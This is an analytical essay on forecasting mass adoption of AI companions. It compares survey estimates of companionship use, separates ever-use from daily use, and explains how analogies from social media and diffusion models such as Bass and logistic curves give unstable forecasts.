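# Forecasting mass adoption of AI companions from the history of social media, online dating and video games

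## What is being forecast, and why social media is the usual comparison

AI companions are AI systems that people use for friendship, emotional support, social role-play or romance. Some are apps made for that purpose, such as Replika and Character.AI, but many people also use general chatbots such as ChatGPT as companions. Chatbots that can hold a free-flowing conversation reached a mass public only in late 2022, so there is little history to extrapolate from. Forecasters who want to estimate how many people will use AI companions in 2030 or 2040 therefore tend to rely on the history of an older technology, usually social media.

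*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) asked experts what share of US adults would, in various future years, report using AI for companionship at least once a day. One panelist wrote that Facebook's growth among US adults "may be the best analogy for the potential scale and trajectory" of AI companions, noting that about half of adults used Facebook daily in 2021 and that general use had peaked at 72% in 2015. A July 2025 poll found that 6% of US adults used AI for companionship daily. Matching Facebook's daily use would take roughly an eightfold rise, well beyond the 30% that the median expert expected by 2040.

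This comparison depends on several assumptions. The panelist's two Facebook figures measure different things, and only the daily one matches the question. AI companions would also need a counterpart to whatever carried Facebook to half the country. The obvious candidate is that Facebook became more useful to each person as their friends joined, but a chatbot can keep someone company equally well however few other people use it. About as many people would have to want artificial company as wanted to keep up with people they knew, and they would have to keep wanting it after the novelty wore off. Facebook would also have to be a fairly typical case, but it is one of the most successful consumer products ever made, and the panelist chose it knowing how it had turned out.

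Still, there are decent reasons why people compare AI companions to social media first. Chan (2023), in *Embracing the Future*, an essay for the venture capital firm a16z, arranged emotional needs in a pyramid, from wanting to be seen up to wanting to be understood, and matched each need to something people already do on social apps. If chatbots meet the same needs, the same people might want them. In TheWrap's *Why AI Is the New Social Media*, chatbots instead fill a gap that social media left. Mark Zuckerberg had just testified that people spend only 17% of their Facebook time, and 7% of their Instagram time, on friends' posts. That may point to unmet demand for company. It also complicates the analogy, because Facebook evidently kept much of its audience while becoming an entertainment service, so its adoption figures mix demand for two rather different products.

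Social media companies also distribute AI companions. Meta has built them into Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook, as Michael Robb noted in an overview of the products teenagers use. Analysts already compare the two. Autonomy's *Me Myself and AI* (2025), for example, compares the roughly 30 minutes a day that people spend on Facebook or X with the time Character.AI reports for its active users.

### What counts as an AI companion

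Definitions of AI companions differ over whether to go by a system's design or its use. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025) goes by design, defining a companion as an application that prompts users to engage with it in an emotionally meaningful way. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) goes by capability and covers any chatbot that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. It exempts customer-service bots, game characters that talk only about the game, and smart speakers that form no lasting relationship. It also exempts productivity tools, but only if people use them for nothing else, so a general chatbot could well fall within the law. New York's earlier statute is slightly narrower, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*,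 because it also refers to a bot's ability to remember the user's history or start a conversation unprompted.

For a forecast of adoption, how people use an AI system is a better test than how it is labelled, because people ignore the label. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 people who spent more than three hours a week with either ChatGPT or Replika, and interviewed 30 heavy users. Some used Replika as a writing assistant, and some confided in ChatGPT. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) sampled 467 British and American adults who talk to AI socially. Three-quarters named a general chatbot as their companion, and only a fifth named a dedicated companion app, meaning a product built and sold for companionship. A forecast limited to dedicated apps would miss most of these people. The wider category, companionship use, includes any use of an AI system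 for company or emotional support.

The trouble with the wider category is its edge. Qian and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the use of general chatbots is companionship and arrived at a range from 3.4% to 39.8%. The low figure comes from Anthropic's analysis of about 4.5 million conversations with its model Claude, and counts only emotional conversations, companionship and role-play. The high one comes from an OpenAI experiment with ChatGPT, and counts small talk as well. Nearly everything downstream depends on that choice. On the low figure, AI companions drew 46 million visits a month in the UK in early 2025, fewer than Instagram's 67 million. On the high figure they drew 91 million and beat it. (The comparison flatters them either way if, as seems likely, it leaves out Instagram's phone app.)

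Pollsters have mostly not defined AI companionship precisely. The July 2025 poll that supplied the expert panel's baseline let respondents decide what "companionship" meant. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) counts everyone who has used a language model for social, emotional or personal purposes as "AI companion users", a group that included 27% of US adults online. Summaries can also change a forecast's meaning. The expert panel forecast the share of adults who would tell a pollster that they use AI for companionship. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) summarises this as the share who will "use an AI companion daily", which a reader could easily take to mean only apps like Replika.

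A vague target can make a forecast impossible to score. In May 2021, MaxR (2021) opened a question about romantic AI companions before 2025 on Metaculus, a site where volunteers forecast future events. The community's estimate was 5.84 million. Metaculus resolved the question as "Ambiguous" in February 2025.

### A short history of the products

Conversational programs go back to ELIZA, which ran at MIT in 1966 and followed hand-written rules. The first to reach a mass audience as a companion was XiaoIce, which Microsoft launched in China in May 2014. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2018) describes how its designers intended it from the start to form long-term emotional bonds and tuned it to keep conversations going, with sessions averaging 23 turns. The paper also reports more than 660 million "active users", then explains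 in brackets that this means subscribed users, who may never have written to XiaoIce again after subscribing. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) gives 100 million. Some of the gap may be growth, but it seems at least as likely that the two papers counted different things.

Replika followed in 2017. Manoli and colleagues report that it grew from 2 million users in early 2018 to over 30 million by August 2024, though these too are probably sign-ups. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) reports that Replika had half a million downloads in April 2020, early in the pandemic, its most in any month up to then.

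Character.AI, where people talk to invented or borrowed characters and can make their own, opened to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. It became the leading platform of its kind, with a reported 20 million monthly users. After lawsuits over teenagers' suicides, the company barred under-18s from open-ended chat in November 2025. In October 2026 it filed for bankruptcy, citing high costs and possible legal liabilities, and Disney agreed to buy assets for $20 million. It would be a mistake to forecast the end of AI companions from the failure of Character.AI, because so much companionship use happens on general chatbots.

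General assistants and social platforms also added companions. Snapchat introduced a chatbot called My AI in 2023, and on 14 July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released companion characters in its Grok app for paying subscribers. Rauh and colleagues cite a count of active dedicated apps that rose from 16 in 2022 to 86 in 2024 and 337 by July 2025. This growth suggests that developers expected customers, but it is weak evidence of how many customers they got.

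### Four quantities a forecast can target

Ever-use is the share of people who have tried something at least once. Monthly use is the share who used it in the past month, and daily use is the share who say they use it at least once a day. Hours measure intensity, or how much time users spend on it. Unlike the other three measures, ever-use almost never falls, because people who have tried a product still count after they quit. It will stay high for decades after everyone has dropped a fad.

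Web traffic data that Qian and colleagues collected for January to March 2025 show how much these quantities can diverge. They compared romantic and sexual companion sites with "mixed-use" platforms, which combine romance with friendship, support or practical help. The last two rows below come from multiplying their averages.

| | Romantic and sexual sites | Mixed-use platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors per month | 29 million | 13 million |
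| Visits per visitor per month | 3 | 16 |
| Minutes per visit | 5 | 6 |
| Visitors on an average day, at most | 2.9 million | 6.9 million |
| Total hours per month | 7 million | 21 million |

Romantic sites have more than twice as many monthly visitors as mixed-use platforms, and the number of people who have ever used them must be at least as high as their monthly count. But mixed-use platforms probably have more daily visitors, and people spend almost three times as many hours on them in total, because the average visitor spends 96 minutes a month on a mixed-use platform and 15 on a romantic site. These estimates are rough, since the averages weight tiny and huge sites equally and someone who visits two sites may be counted twice. Still, the errors would have to be large to close the gap in hours, and a forecaster who looked only at monthly visitors would have wrongly concluded that romantic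 sites take up more of people's time.

Snapchat's My AI is a single-product example of the same point. In its first two months, 150 million people sent it more than 10 billion messages, a large total but only about one message per person per day.

### Arguing from the product and arguing from precedent

Once the target is settled, a forecaster can reason from the product, asking what it does, who would want it and what the next version will add. Or they can set those details aside and look up how similar products fared. Psychologists call the first approach the inside view and the second the outside view.

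A forecast by a16z (2023), which had invested in Character.AI, relies heavily on the inside view. In June 2023, a16z predicted that AI companions would "soon become commonplace". It argued that language models had freed chatbots from scripts, that chatbots are always available, that Americans were marrying later or not at all, and that video calls with avatars were on the way. It also reviewed earlier chatbots, including ELIZA, Clippy, SmarterChild, Alicebot and Kuki, and conceded that none had made a lasting impression on consumers, but it set that record aside on the ground that "this time really is different".

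An outside view would begin with that list. The reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred among them. Here the base rate of lasting success is zero in five. If the class were Facebook, Instagram and TikTok instead, it would be three in three, but only because of survivorship bias, the error of drawing lessons solely from cases that succeeded. A fair class would include the social networks and virtual friends that hardly anyone remembers, which are tedious to find. The objection from a16z also has force, because the old chatbots were bad at conversation and current ones are good at it, so the five failures are weak evidence about current chatbots. A forecaster therefore still relies on the inside view when choosing which cases to include.

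Forecasters can also use precedent to estimate a ceiling, the share of people at which adoption levels off. The Facebook argument implies a ceiling of around half of adults for daily use. A more sceptical respondent in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey argued that AI companionship should level off at about a quarter of US adults, the share they said go to therapy. The institute's researchers suspect that this figure came from a survey in which 23% of adults had received counselling or psychiatric medication in the past year. If so, it includes people who only took medication, and it measures use over a year rather than daily use. Even if the figure were correct, people might want companions for different reasons than they want therapists.

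Churn, the rate at which users stop, affects whether adoption stays at its ceiling. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active Character.AI users and contacted them again about a year later. Of the 439 who answered again, 108, or about a quarter, had given up chatbots entirely, though the rate among those who never replied could be quite different. Churn also widens the gap between ever-use and current use. If a million new people tried an app every month and stayed for three months on average, the app would settle at three million users, while the number who had ever tried it grew by twelve million a year.

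A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people join. Network effects speed up growth once a product has caught on, and they reduce churn, since anyone who leaves Facebook also leaves behind the friends who still use it. Companion apps have at most a weak network effect. Character.AI's users made characters for one another, so more users meant more choice, but a person attached to one character gains little from the millions of others. AI companions can therefore spread without users' friends joining first, and users can quit without losing touch with their friends.

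## How many people use AI companions now

In surveys from 2025 and 2026, the share of people who use AI companions ranges from 4% to 72%. The estimates differ because pollsters questioned different groups of people and, more importantly, counted different things, not because adoption changed that much in a year.

The 4% comes from Pew Research Center (2026), a US polling organisation, which asked adults whether they use chatbots for companionship. The 72% comes from Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises parents on technology, which asked teenagers whether they had ever used an AI companion. Other surveys fall in between. In the US, AP-NORC's *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption* (2025) found that 16% of adults had used AI for companionship at some point. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, counted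 27% of online American adults as companion users. In the UK, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found 33%, and *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) found 20.2%.

| Survey | Who answered, and when | What counted as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | "Ever use" chatbots for companionship | 4% |
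| Pew Research Center | The same adults | "Ever use" chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| AP-NORC | 1,437 US adults, July 2025 | Ever used AI for companionship | 16% (6% daily) |
| Rainie and Husser | 4,031 US adults online, May 2026 | Any of seven personal uses in the past six months, including entertainment | 27% |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults, published 2025 | AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% (8% weekly, 4% daily) |
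| Enock and Margetts | 2,002 UK adults, December 2025 | Ever used a companion chatbot on a character-based platform | 20.2% |
| Common Sense Media | 1,060 US teenagers aged 13 to 17, spring 2025 | Ever used an AI companion | 72% (52% at least a few times a month) |

### How the question changes the answer

Pew's results depend heavily on wording. In its survey, 49% of US adults said they use chatbots, and Pew asked those users what they use them for. Of all US adults, 4% said they use chatbots for companionship, 10% for emotional support or advice, and 25% for fun or entertainment. Pew asked the same people about all three uses in the same week, so the sixfold difference between the lowest and highest shares comes only from what each item describes.

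That spread also explains most of the gap between the Pew and Elon figures. In the Elon poll, Rainie and Husser counted anyone who had recently used AI for at least one of seven purposes: entertainment, sharing thoughts and experiences, advice on personal matters, company when lonely, discussing feelings, role-play and romantic chat. Two-thirds of the people they counted chose entertainment, and only a fifth chose company when lonely. The two polls look much more alike when each use is calculated as a share of everyone surveyed.

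| Purpose | Pew Research Center, share of US adults | Rainie and Husser, share of US adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 4% (companionship) | 5% (company when lonely) |
| Advice | 10% (emotional support or advice) | 10% (advice on personal matters) |
| Entertainment | 25% | 18% |

The underlying answers don't suggest that use of AI companions rose sharply between February and May 2026, despite the gap between Pew's 4% and Elon's 27%.

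AP-NORC's figures are harder to reconcile with Pew's. Part of the gap comes from the tense of the questions. AP-NORC counted everyone who had ever used AI for companionship, while Pew asked what people "ever use" chatbots for, and someone who tried it once in 2023 could reasonably say no to that. If tense explained the whole gap, about three in four people who had tried AI companionship would have stopped. But tense cannot explain why 6% of AP-NORC's respondents used AI for companionship daily, while seven months later only 4% of Pew's used it for companionship at all.

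Sampling error explains a little of the gap between the two polls. AP-NORC's stated margin of 3.6 points applies to answers near 50%, and for an answer of 6% the margin is about 1.7 points. The true figure could therefore be just over 4%, but then practically everyone in Pew's 4% would have to be a daily user. The polls also differ in scope. AP-NORC asked about AI in general, while Pew asked only people who had already said they use a chatbot "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot", which may have screened out people who talk to a smart speaker or to a character inside a social app.

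It also seems likely that some of AP-NORC's daily users were reporting how often they use AI for anything. Six in sixteen is 38%, a remarkably high rate of daily use among people who had ever tried AI for companionship. Kirk and colleagues found that about 12% of people who had used AI for company or support within the past year did so daily.

Surveys of teenagers show an even wider gap. Silberling (2026), in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*, reported on a separate Pew survey in which 16% of US teenagers used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Common Sense's 72% is more than four times Pew's figure for casual conversation. Common Sense asked about a type of product, so it counted teenagers who had tried one only once, out of curiosity. Only about a third of its respondents had used an AI companion for social interaction or relationships.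 Even that is double Pew's 16%, perhaps because it includes past use and role-play. The 72% would be a poor starting point for a forecast about adults, because it counts anyone who has ever used a companion and because teenagers take to chatbots more readily than adults do.

### What people call their own use

People also classify the same behaviour differently depending on how a researcher asks. Yutong Zhang and colleagues surveyed about 1,100 users of Character.AI in 2025. Only 11.8% named companionship as their main use, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe their chatbot. A person can open an app for entertainment and become fond of a character. Classification is therefore difficult even among users of a dedicated companion app, not just when comparing a general assistant such as ChatGPT with a companion app such as Replika.

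In the Elon survey, Rainie and Husser asked the same 1,000 companion users about their relationship with AI in two ways. Given three descriptions, 45% chose "just a tool", 38% chose mostly a tool with some friendly conversation, and 17% chose something like a friend or confidante. But 31% said yes when asked simply whether they consider AI a friend, and another 15% said it was more complicated than that. Apparently, quite a few people who call AI a friend will choose a milder description if they are offered one.

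The share of companion users who turn to AI when lonely also depends on how the question is asked. A fifth ticked company when lonely as something they had used AI for in the past six months. Later in the questionnaire, 38% agreed with the statement "I sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone". That statement has no time limit, and survey respondents tend to agree with statements they are shown. The two results are equivalent to 5% and 10% of American adults online.

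None of these answers is the true one. For a forecaster, this means that use can appear to double between two surveys only because the wording changed.

### Who ends up in the sample

Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid research. They set quotas for age, gender and region, but quotas cannot correct for everyone on Prolific being comfortable online. In their sample, 92.7% had used a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. An Ipsos study for the BBC, published in February 2026, found that 58% of the UK public had. Enock and Margetts acknowledge that their overall rates of use are unlikely to represent the country.

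Kirk and colleagues matched their participants to the census, but the participants had also agreed to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. People who dislike chatbots presumably avoid such studies, so the 33% figure and the 4% figure for daily use are probably both too high for the UK as a whole.

Pew and AP-NORC recruit their panels by random sampling, which is better but still imperfect. Pew's cumulative response rate, which accounts for losses at every stage from recruitment to the final questionnaire, was 3%. Weighting can correct the mix of ages and incomes, but it does much less to correct for panel members who feel differently about technology than other people of the same age and income.

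Polls differ a lot even on basic chatbot use. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% of US adults had used a language model in the past week, in a poll that closed on 18 May 2026. Three months earlier, Pew had found that only 49% used chatbots at all. Rainie and Husser's poll, for the same Elon centre as Rainie and Anderson's, opened on 18 May. Its tables imply that only about 35% of adults online used chatbots at least a few times a week, or roughly 49% including those who used them a few times a month. When polls differ this much on chatbot use, there is little reason to trust any of them to within a point or two on companionship.

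Surveys are especially likely to overstate rare behaviour. If 2% of adults used an AI companion every day, and another 2% of respondents clicked yes to everything to finish quickly, the survey would report about 4%, double the true figure. The same careless answers would barely change a figure of 50%. Users who are too embarrassed to admit their use can distort the estimate less, because there are so few users to miss.

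Respondents can also misremember their use, and no sample design can remove that error. The surveys ask about the past six months, the past year, or a whole lifetime, and few people keep count of their conversations. Someone who talked to ChatGPT every night during a bad fortnight in March might describe that in May as daily use, or might not think of it as companionship at all. People also tend to misdate memorable events, so they could easily count a long talk with a chatbot fourteen months ago as part of "the past year".

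### From ever-use to daily use

The high figures shrink quickly when converted into daily use. Of the 20.2% in Enock and Margetts's sample who had ever used a companion platform, 7.6% used one daily, 20.8% several times a week and 15.6% about once a week. Nearly a third had only used one once or twice. As shares of the whole sample:

- Daily: 0.202 × 0.076 = 0.015, or about 1.5% of adults.
- At least weekly: 0.202 × (0.076 + 0.208 + 0.156) = 0.089, or about 9% of adults.

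The daily figure comes from about 31 of 2,002 people, so chance alone makes anything between 1% and 2% plausible. The sample's enthusiasm for AI also inflates it. Ipsos found that 58% of people use language models, compared with 92.7% in Enock and Margetts's sample, and scaling down by that ratio gives about 1% daily and 5.6% weekly. This correction assumes that companion use is as common among ordinary users of language models as among those on Prolific, so the corrected figures are probably still too high.

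A more serious doubt is whether Enock and Margetts's 20.2% is accurate. Kirk and colleagues report that 5% used AI designed specifically for companionship and 68% used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT. These are most likely percentages of the people who had used AI for company or support, because only 33% of all participants had done so. If so, fewer than 2% of all participants had used a dedicated companion app in the past year, less than a tenth of the share Enock and Margetts found had ever used one.

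People who tried an app and left explain some of that gap, but there would have to be a lot of them to explain all of it. The American evidence is closer to the lower figure. Pew found that 3% of US adults use Character.AI, and Rainie and Husser's tables imply that about 2% of adults online had used it in the past six months. Enock and Margetts defined the term carefully, as a chatbot designed for emotional support, friendship and conversation, and gave Character.AI and Replika as examples. But they added "or similar", so some respondents may have counted ChatGPT because they confide in it.

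### What chat logs add

AI companies can see what people type, so their figures don't depend on what users remember. In the Anthropic analysis that Qian and colleagues drew on, emotional conversations of every kind made up 2.9% of conversations with Claude, and companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. (The 3.4% that Qian and colleagues use seems to count companionship and role-play twice.) In a 2025 paper, *How People Use ChatGPT*, OpenAI's researchers classed 1.9% of messages as relationships and personal reflection and another 0.4% as games and role-play. Both analyses suggest that companionship is a small part of what people use general chatbots for.

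The share of chatbot conversations that are for company can be very different from the share of users who have them. Suppose a chatbot's users average 30 conversations a month and 3% of all conversations are for company, or 0.9 per user. This could mean that 90% of users have exactly one such conversation a month, perhaps when something upsets them. It could also mean that 3% of users talk to it for company once a day and for nothing else, while everyone else uses it only for other things. A survey of monthly companionship use would report 90% in the first case and 3% in the second.

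The same arithmetic limits daily use. On this imaginary chatbot, at most 3% of users could have a conversation for company every day, because there are too few such conversations for more. With twice as many conversations per user, the limit would be 6%. So a low share of these conversations in the logs is consistent with many occasional users, but harder to reconcile with a large group of daily ones.

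The logs are also incomplete because they leave out dedicated apps, where companionship is most concentrated. Estimates from them depend on how a company labels mixed conversations, such as one that starts with a cover letter and turns into a long talk about problems with a boss.

### A baseline for daily use

Narrowly defined, daily use of AI companions means opening a dedicated companion app at least once a day. The highest defensible figure is Enock and Margetts's 1.5%, before any correction for their sample. A low estimate can start with the 3% of US adults who use Character.AI, or the fewer than 2% of Kirk and colleagues' sample who used a dedicated app. If between one in thirteen and one in eight of them do so daily, the rates found among Enock and Margetts's companion users and Kirk and colleagues' wider group, the result is between 0.1% and 0.4%. A reasonable range is 0.2% to 1.5%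 of adults, and the true figure is probably below 1%.

A broad definition also includes using general chatbots for companionship. The only direct measurements are AP-NORC's 6% and Kirk and colleagues' 4%, and there are reasons to think both are too high. Pew found that between 10% and 14% of US adults use chatbots for companionship, emotional support or advice, depending on how much the groups overlap. If one in eight of them does so daily, between 1.2% and 1.8% of US adults are daily users. This indirect estimate is probably too low, because Pew's wording leaves out social conversation and role-play, and misses people who do not think of what they use as a chatbot.

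Rainie and Husser's survey puts a rough upper limit on daily companionship at about 10% of adults online. That is the share who were companion users and used chatbots daily for any purpose, so it includes people who use ChatGPT every day at work and once asked it for a joke. The limit could be somewhat too low, because the same tables imply that only about 15% of adults online use chatbots daily, compared with 24% of all adults in Pew's survey. Even so, daily companionship could be much above 6% only if most of these daily users sought company every day, which does not fit with 45% of companion users calling AI just a tool.

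A range of 1.5% to 6% therefore seems right for the broad definition, with a best guess of about 3%. Both ranges mix British and American data, so they hold only if the two countries are roughly alike. A forecast that will be judged against a future AP-NORC poll should still start from 6%, because whatever inflated that answer in 2025 would probably inflate it again.

### Whether use is rising

No pollster appears to have published results for the same question about adults' companionship use twice. AP-NORC and Common Sense do not seem to have released a second wave, and Pew's results for companionship begin in February 2026. Trends across pollsters depend on which polls are compared. Use would appear to have risen by more than two-thirds if AP-NORC's 16% in July 2025 is compared with Elon's 27% in May 2026, but to have fallen by three-quarters if the same 16% is compared with Pew's 4%.

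General use of AI, on the other hand, has clearly risen. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of US adults who use AI daily for personal activities rose from 14% in April 2025 to 19% in August and 21% in November, though the last increase is small enough to be noise. Weekly use of language models rose from 52% in early 2025 to 65% in May 2026 in the Elon polls that Rainie and Anderson describe. Pew found that the share of adults who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18% in July 2023 to 23% in early 2024 and 34% in early 2025. In February 2026, 44% said they currently use it.

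This growth increases the number of people who might start confiding in a chatbot, but use for companionship may not grow in proportion. People who start using ChatGPT late, perhaps because their employer wants them to, may be less likely to treat it as a companion than those who tried it out of curiosity in 2023. Use for companionship could also rise after general use has levelled off, if existing users gradually grow more attached.

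A second survey wave could miss a small increase in use. With a sample the size of Pew's, a rise from 4% to 5% would be just large enough to distinguish from sampling error. With a sample the size of AP-NORC's, daily use would have to rise from 6% to between 8% and 9% to give confidence that it had increased at all.

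## How growth curves are fitted, and what early data cannot show

Only one usable poll measures daily companionship use, so forecasters have no trend to extend. In such cases, they usually assume a shape for the diffusion curve, which shows the share of people using a technology over time, and fit it to whatever data exist. The curve is normally S-shaped. Growth is slow while few people know about a product, speeds up as it becomes familiar, and slows again once most people who want it have it.

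### The logistic curve and the Bass model

The simplest S-shaped curve is the logistic:

share using at time t = m / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here m is the ceiling, r is the initial percentage growth rate, and t₀ is the midpoint, when use reaches half the ceiling and is rising fastest. Growth is almost exponential at first, but the percentage rate falls as use approaches the ceiling. At the midpoint, it is half of r.

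The logistic curve describes growth without explaining it. The marketing scholar Frank Bass proposed an explanation in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969): when people first buy a product depends on how many others have already bought it. According to *The Bass Model*, a technical note on the method, people who have not yet adopted a product do so at a rate of

p + q × (Y / m)

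where Y is the share of people who have adopted so far. The coefficient of innovation, p, stands for influence from outside, such as advertising and news coverage. The coefficient of imitation, q, stands for the influence of existing users, which grows as Y approaches the ceiling. Multiplying this rate by the people still to be won over, m − Y, gives the number of new adopters per year.

Suppose the ceiling is 30% of adults, p is 0.03 and q is 0.38. At launch there is nobody to imitate, so adoption grows by 0.03 × 30, or 0.9 percentage points a year. Once 10% of adults have adopted, outside influence adds 0.6 points a year and imitation adds 2.5. If p were zero, the Bass model would reduce to a logistic curve with r equal to q.

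Bass tested the model on historical sales of eleven consumer durables and reported good predictions of when sales peaked and how high. But fitting a curve to a complete sales history is much easier than forecasting sales that have barely begun.

### Borrowing p and q from older products

A new product has no sales history, so forecasters often fit the Bass model to an older product and reuse its p and q. *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales* (Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran, 2013) describes a case from satellite television. Managers forecasting subscriptions for 1994 to 1999 had to judge whether growth would be more like that of colour television in the 1960s or cable in the 1980s, and they chose cable. Forecasters normally take the ceiling from another source, such as a survey of what people intend to buy.

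Another option is to use average parameters from many products. *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) pooled 213 applications from 15 articles and related the parameters to the type of innovation, the country and the method of estimation. An online textbook chapter, *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, gives published averages of 0.0007 to 0.03 for p and 0.38 to 0.53 for q, but does not identify the studies they come from. Across those ranges, the time a product takes to reach half its ceiling varies from about five years, with the highest values of both parameters, to about 17 years, with the lowest.

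Goodwin and colleagues ran an unusually thorough test of the method. They took 23 products launched before 1995, including the VCR and the fax machine, from a database of consumer electronics sold in the US, and fitted the Bass model to each using only sales up to 1995. They then used the p and q values to forecast annual sales of 21 later products, such as digital cameras and smartphones. The errors below are average misses as a percentage of each product's mean annual sales, over 210 yearly observations.

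| Source of p and q | Average error |
|---|---|
| The new product's own sales, in hindsight | 14% |
| The best of the 23 older products, chosen in hindsight | 30% |
| Average of all 23 older products | 53% |
| Average of the five most similar products | 53% |
| The single most similar product | 65% |
| One older product picked at random | 69% |
| Published averages, from two different studies | 69% and 103% |

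The researchers scored similarity on 13 attributes, including price, portability and whether a substitute threatened the product. Forecasts based on the most similar product were not significantly better than forecasts based on a random one. Averaging several products did help, and most of the benefit came from the first five or six.

The 50% error found in the test is at best a rough guide for AI companions, but the ranking of the methods is more likely to apply. The researchers took each new product's ceiling from its own later sales, which a real forecaster could not do, so the method's true errors are probably larger. On the other hand, annual sales are harder to forecast than the number of people who use something, because they include replacements and second purchases.

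One reason for the errors was that imitation had become stronger. The newer products had a q about 0.49 higher on average, perhaps because of the internet or because prices fell faster, and nobody could have predicted that from the older products. Goodwin and colleagues also found no significant difference in p or q between product categories when they analysed 54 products ranging from farm equipment to consumer electronics. So the fact that AI companions and Facebook are both "social" is weak evidence that they will spread at the same speed.

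The Facebook forecast takes both the ceiling and the speed of adoption from a single analogy. Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva (2014), in *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series*, advise against taking the ceiling this way, because the size of markets changes over time. They add that for radical innovations, the chance of finding an older product with a similar pattern may be too low for the method to be worth using. The parameter q covers network effects as well as word of mouth, so a value estimated from Facebook would probably be too high for AI companions, which have at most a weak network effect.

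Estimates from other AI products would be better, but few are available. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) found only a few quantitative diffusion models specific to AI, covering patents, companies and a university. In the university study, AI spread 2.34 times as fast as classical benchmarks would suggest. This is further evidence that older values of q may be too low, although staff and students adopting a work tool are very different from people looking for company.

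### Three ceilings that fit the same data

Suppose that AP-NORC repeated its 2025 poll in 2027 and found that daily use of AI for companionship had risen from 6% of US adults to 10%. Exponential growth through those two points gives 22% in 2030 and 277% in 2040, so a forecaster has to assume a ceiling. A logistic curve has three unknowns (the ceiling, the growth rate and the midpoint), and two data points are too few to determine them. Any ceiling above 10% fits both points exactly if the rate and midpoint are adjusted to match.

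| Assumed ceiling | Midpoint | 2029 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2026 | 13% | 14% | 15% |
| 30% | 2029 | 15% | 18% | 29% |
| 70% | 2033 | 16% | 20% | 61% |

Quintupling the ceiling raises the forecast for 2030 by only six percentage points, but it quadruples the forecast for 2040. Comparisons that forecasters have proposed show the same pattern. If AI companions level off at half of adults, like daily use of Facebook, the curve reaches 19% in 2030 and 46% in 2040. If they level off at a quarter, the supposed share of Americans in therapy, it reaches 17% and 25%. Choosing Facebook over therapy therefore hardly changes the forecast for this decade, but the 2040 figure depends almost entirely on that choice.

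A third poll in 2029 would do little to distinguish a low ceiling from a high one. On these curves, a result of 15% would imply a ceiling of 30%, and 16% would imply a ceiling of 70%, but a poll of AP-NORC's size has a margin of error of about 2.6 points at that level. Even if the first two polls were exactly right, a single new poll could not separate the two ceilings with confidence until about 2031.

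The first two polls would not be exactly right. If the true ceiling is 30% but both polls missed by their full margins of error in opposite directions, the forecast for 2030 could be as low as 8% or as high as 25%. Errors that large are unlikely, but this range is much wider than the range of 2030 forecasts produced by ceilings of 15% and 70%. Sampling error is therefore a larger problem than the ceiling when forecasting 2030, but a smaller one when forecasting 2040.

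Researchers who fit these curves to other technologies run into the same difficulty. *Strategic forecasting of internet of things technologies* (2023), which applies the logistic curve to patents, notes that estimates of the ceiling are especially unstable when a technology is new. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) points out that fits become reliable only when the curve is well advanced, although forecasts are most useful early on. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, some specialists do not trust any estimate of the ceiling made before the curve's midpoint.

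That rule is hard to apply to AI companions, because nobody can tell whether use has passed the midpoint unless they know the ceiling. Use has already passed the midpoint if the ceiling is 15%, but will not reach it for another seven years if the ceiling is 70%.

Software estimates of the ceiling are also biased. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, found that estimated ceilings are often close to the last observed level of adoption, which would mean that growth was nearly over whenever data collection stopped. They simulated diffusion with a known ceiling and found that standard fitting could put the ceiling, m, 20% too low and q 30% too high. In data on twelve real innovations, each 10% rise in observed adoption went with a rise of about 5% in the estimated ceiling. Bemmaor and Lee later showed, in *The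 Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, that p and q can drift the other way, depending on the skew of the curve. An automatic fit to early data on AI companions would therefore tend to predict niche adoption, even if mass adoption was coming.

Some technologies have a natural ceiling on adoption. *Exponential Adoption of Battery Electric Cars* (2023) sets it at the whole car fleet, which is sensible if electric cars will eventually replace the others. *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (2025) assumes values for p, q and the ceiling instead of estimating them from adoption data, so its Bass curve only reflects those assumptions. AI companions have no counterpart to the car fleet. Nearly every adult has a phone that could run one, but phone ownership only limits how many people could use a companion and is weak evidence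 of how many want artificial company every day.

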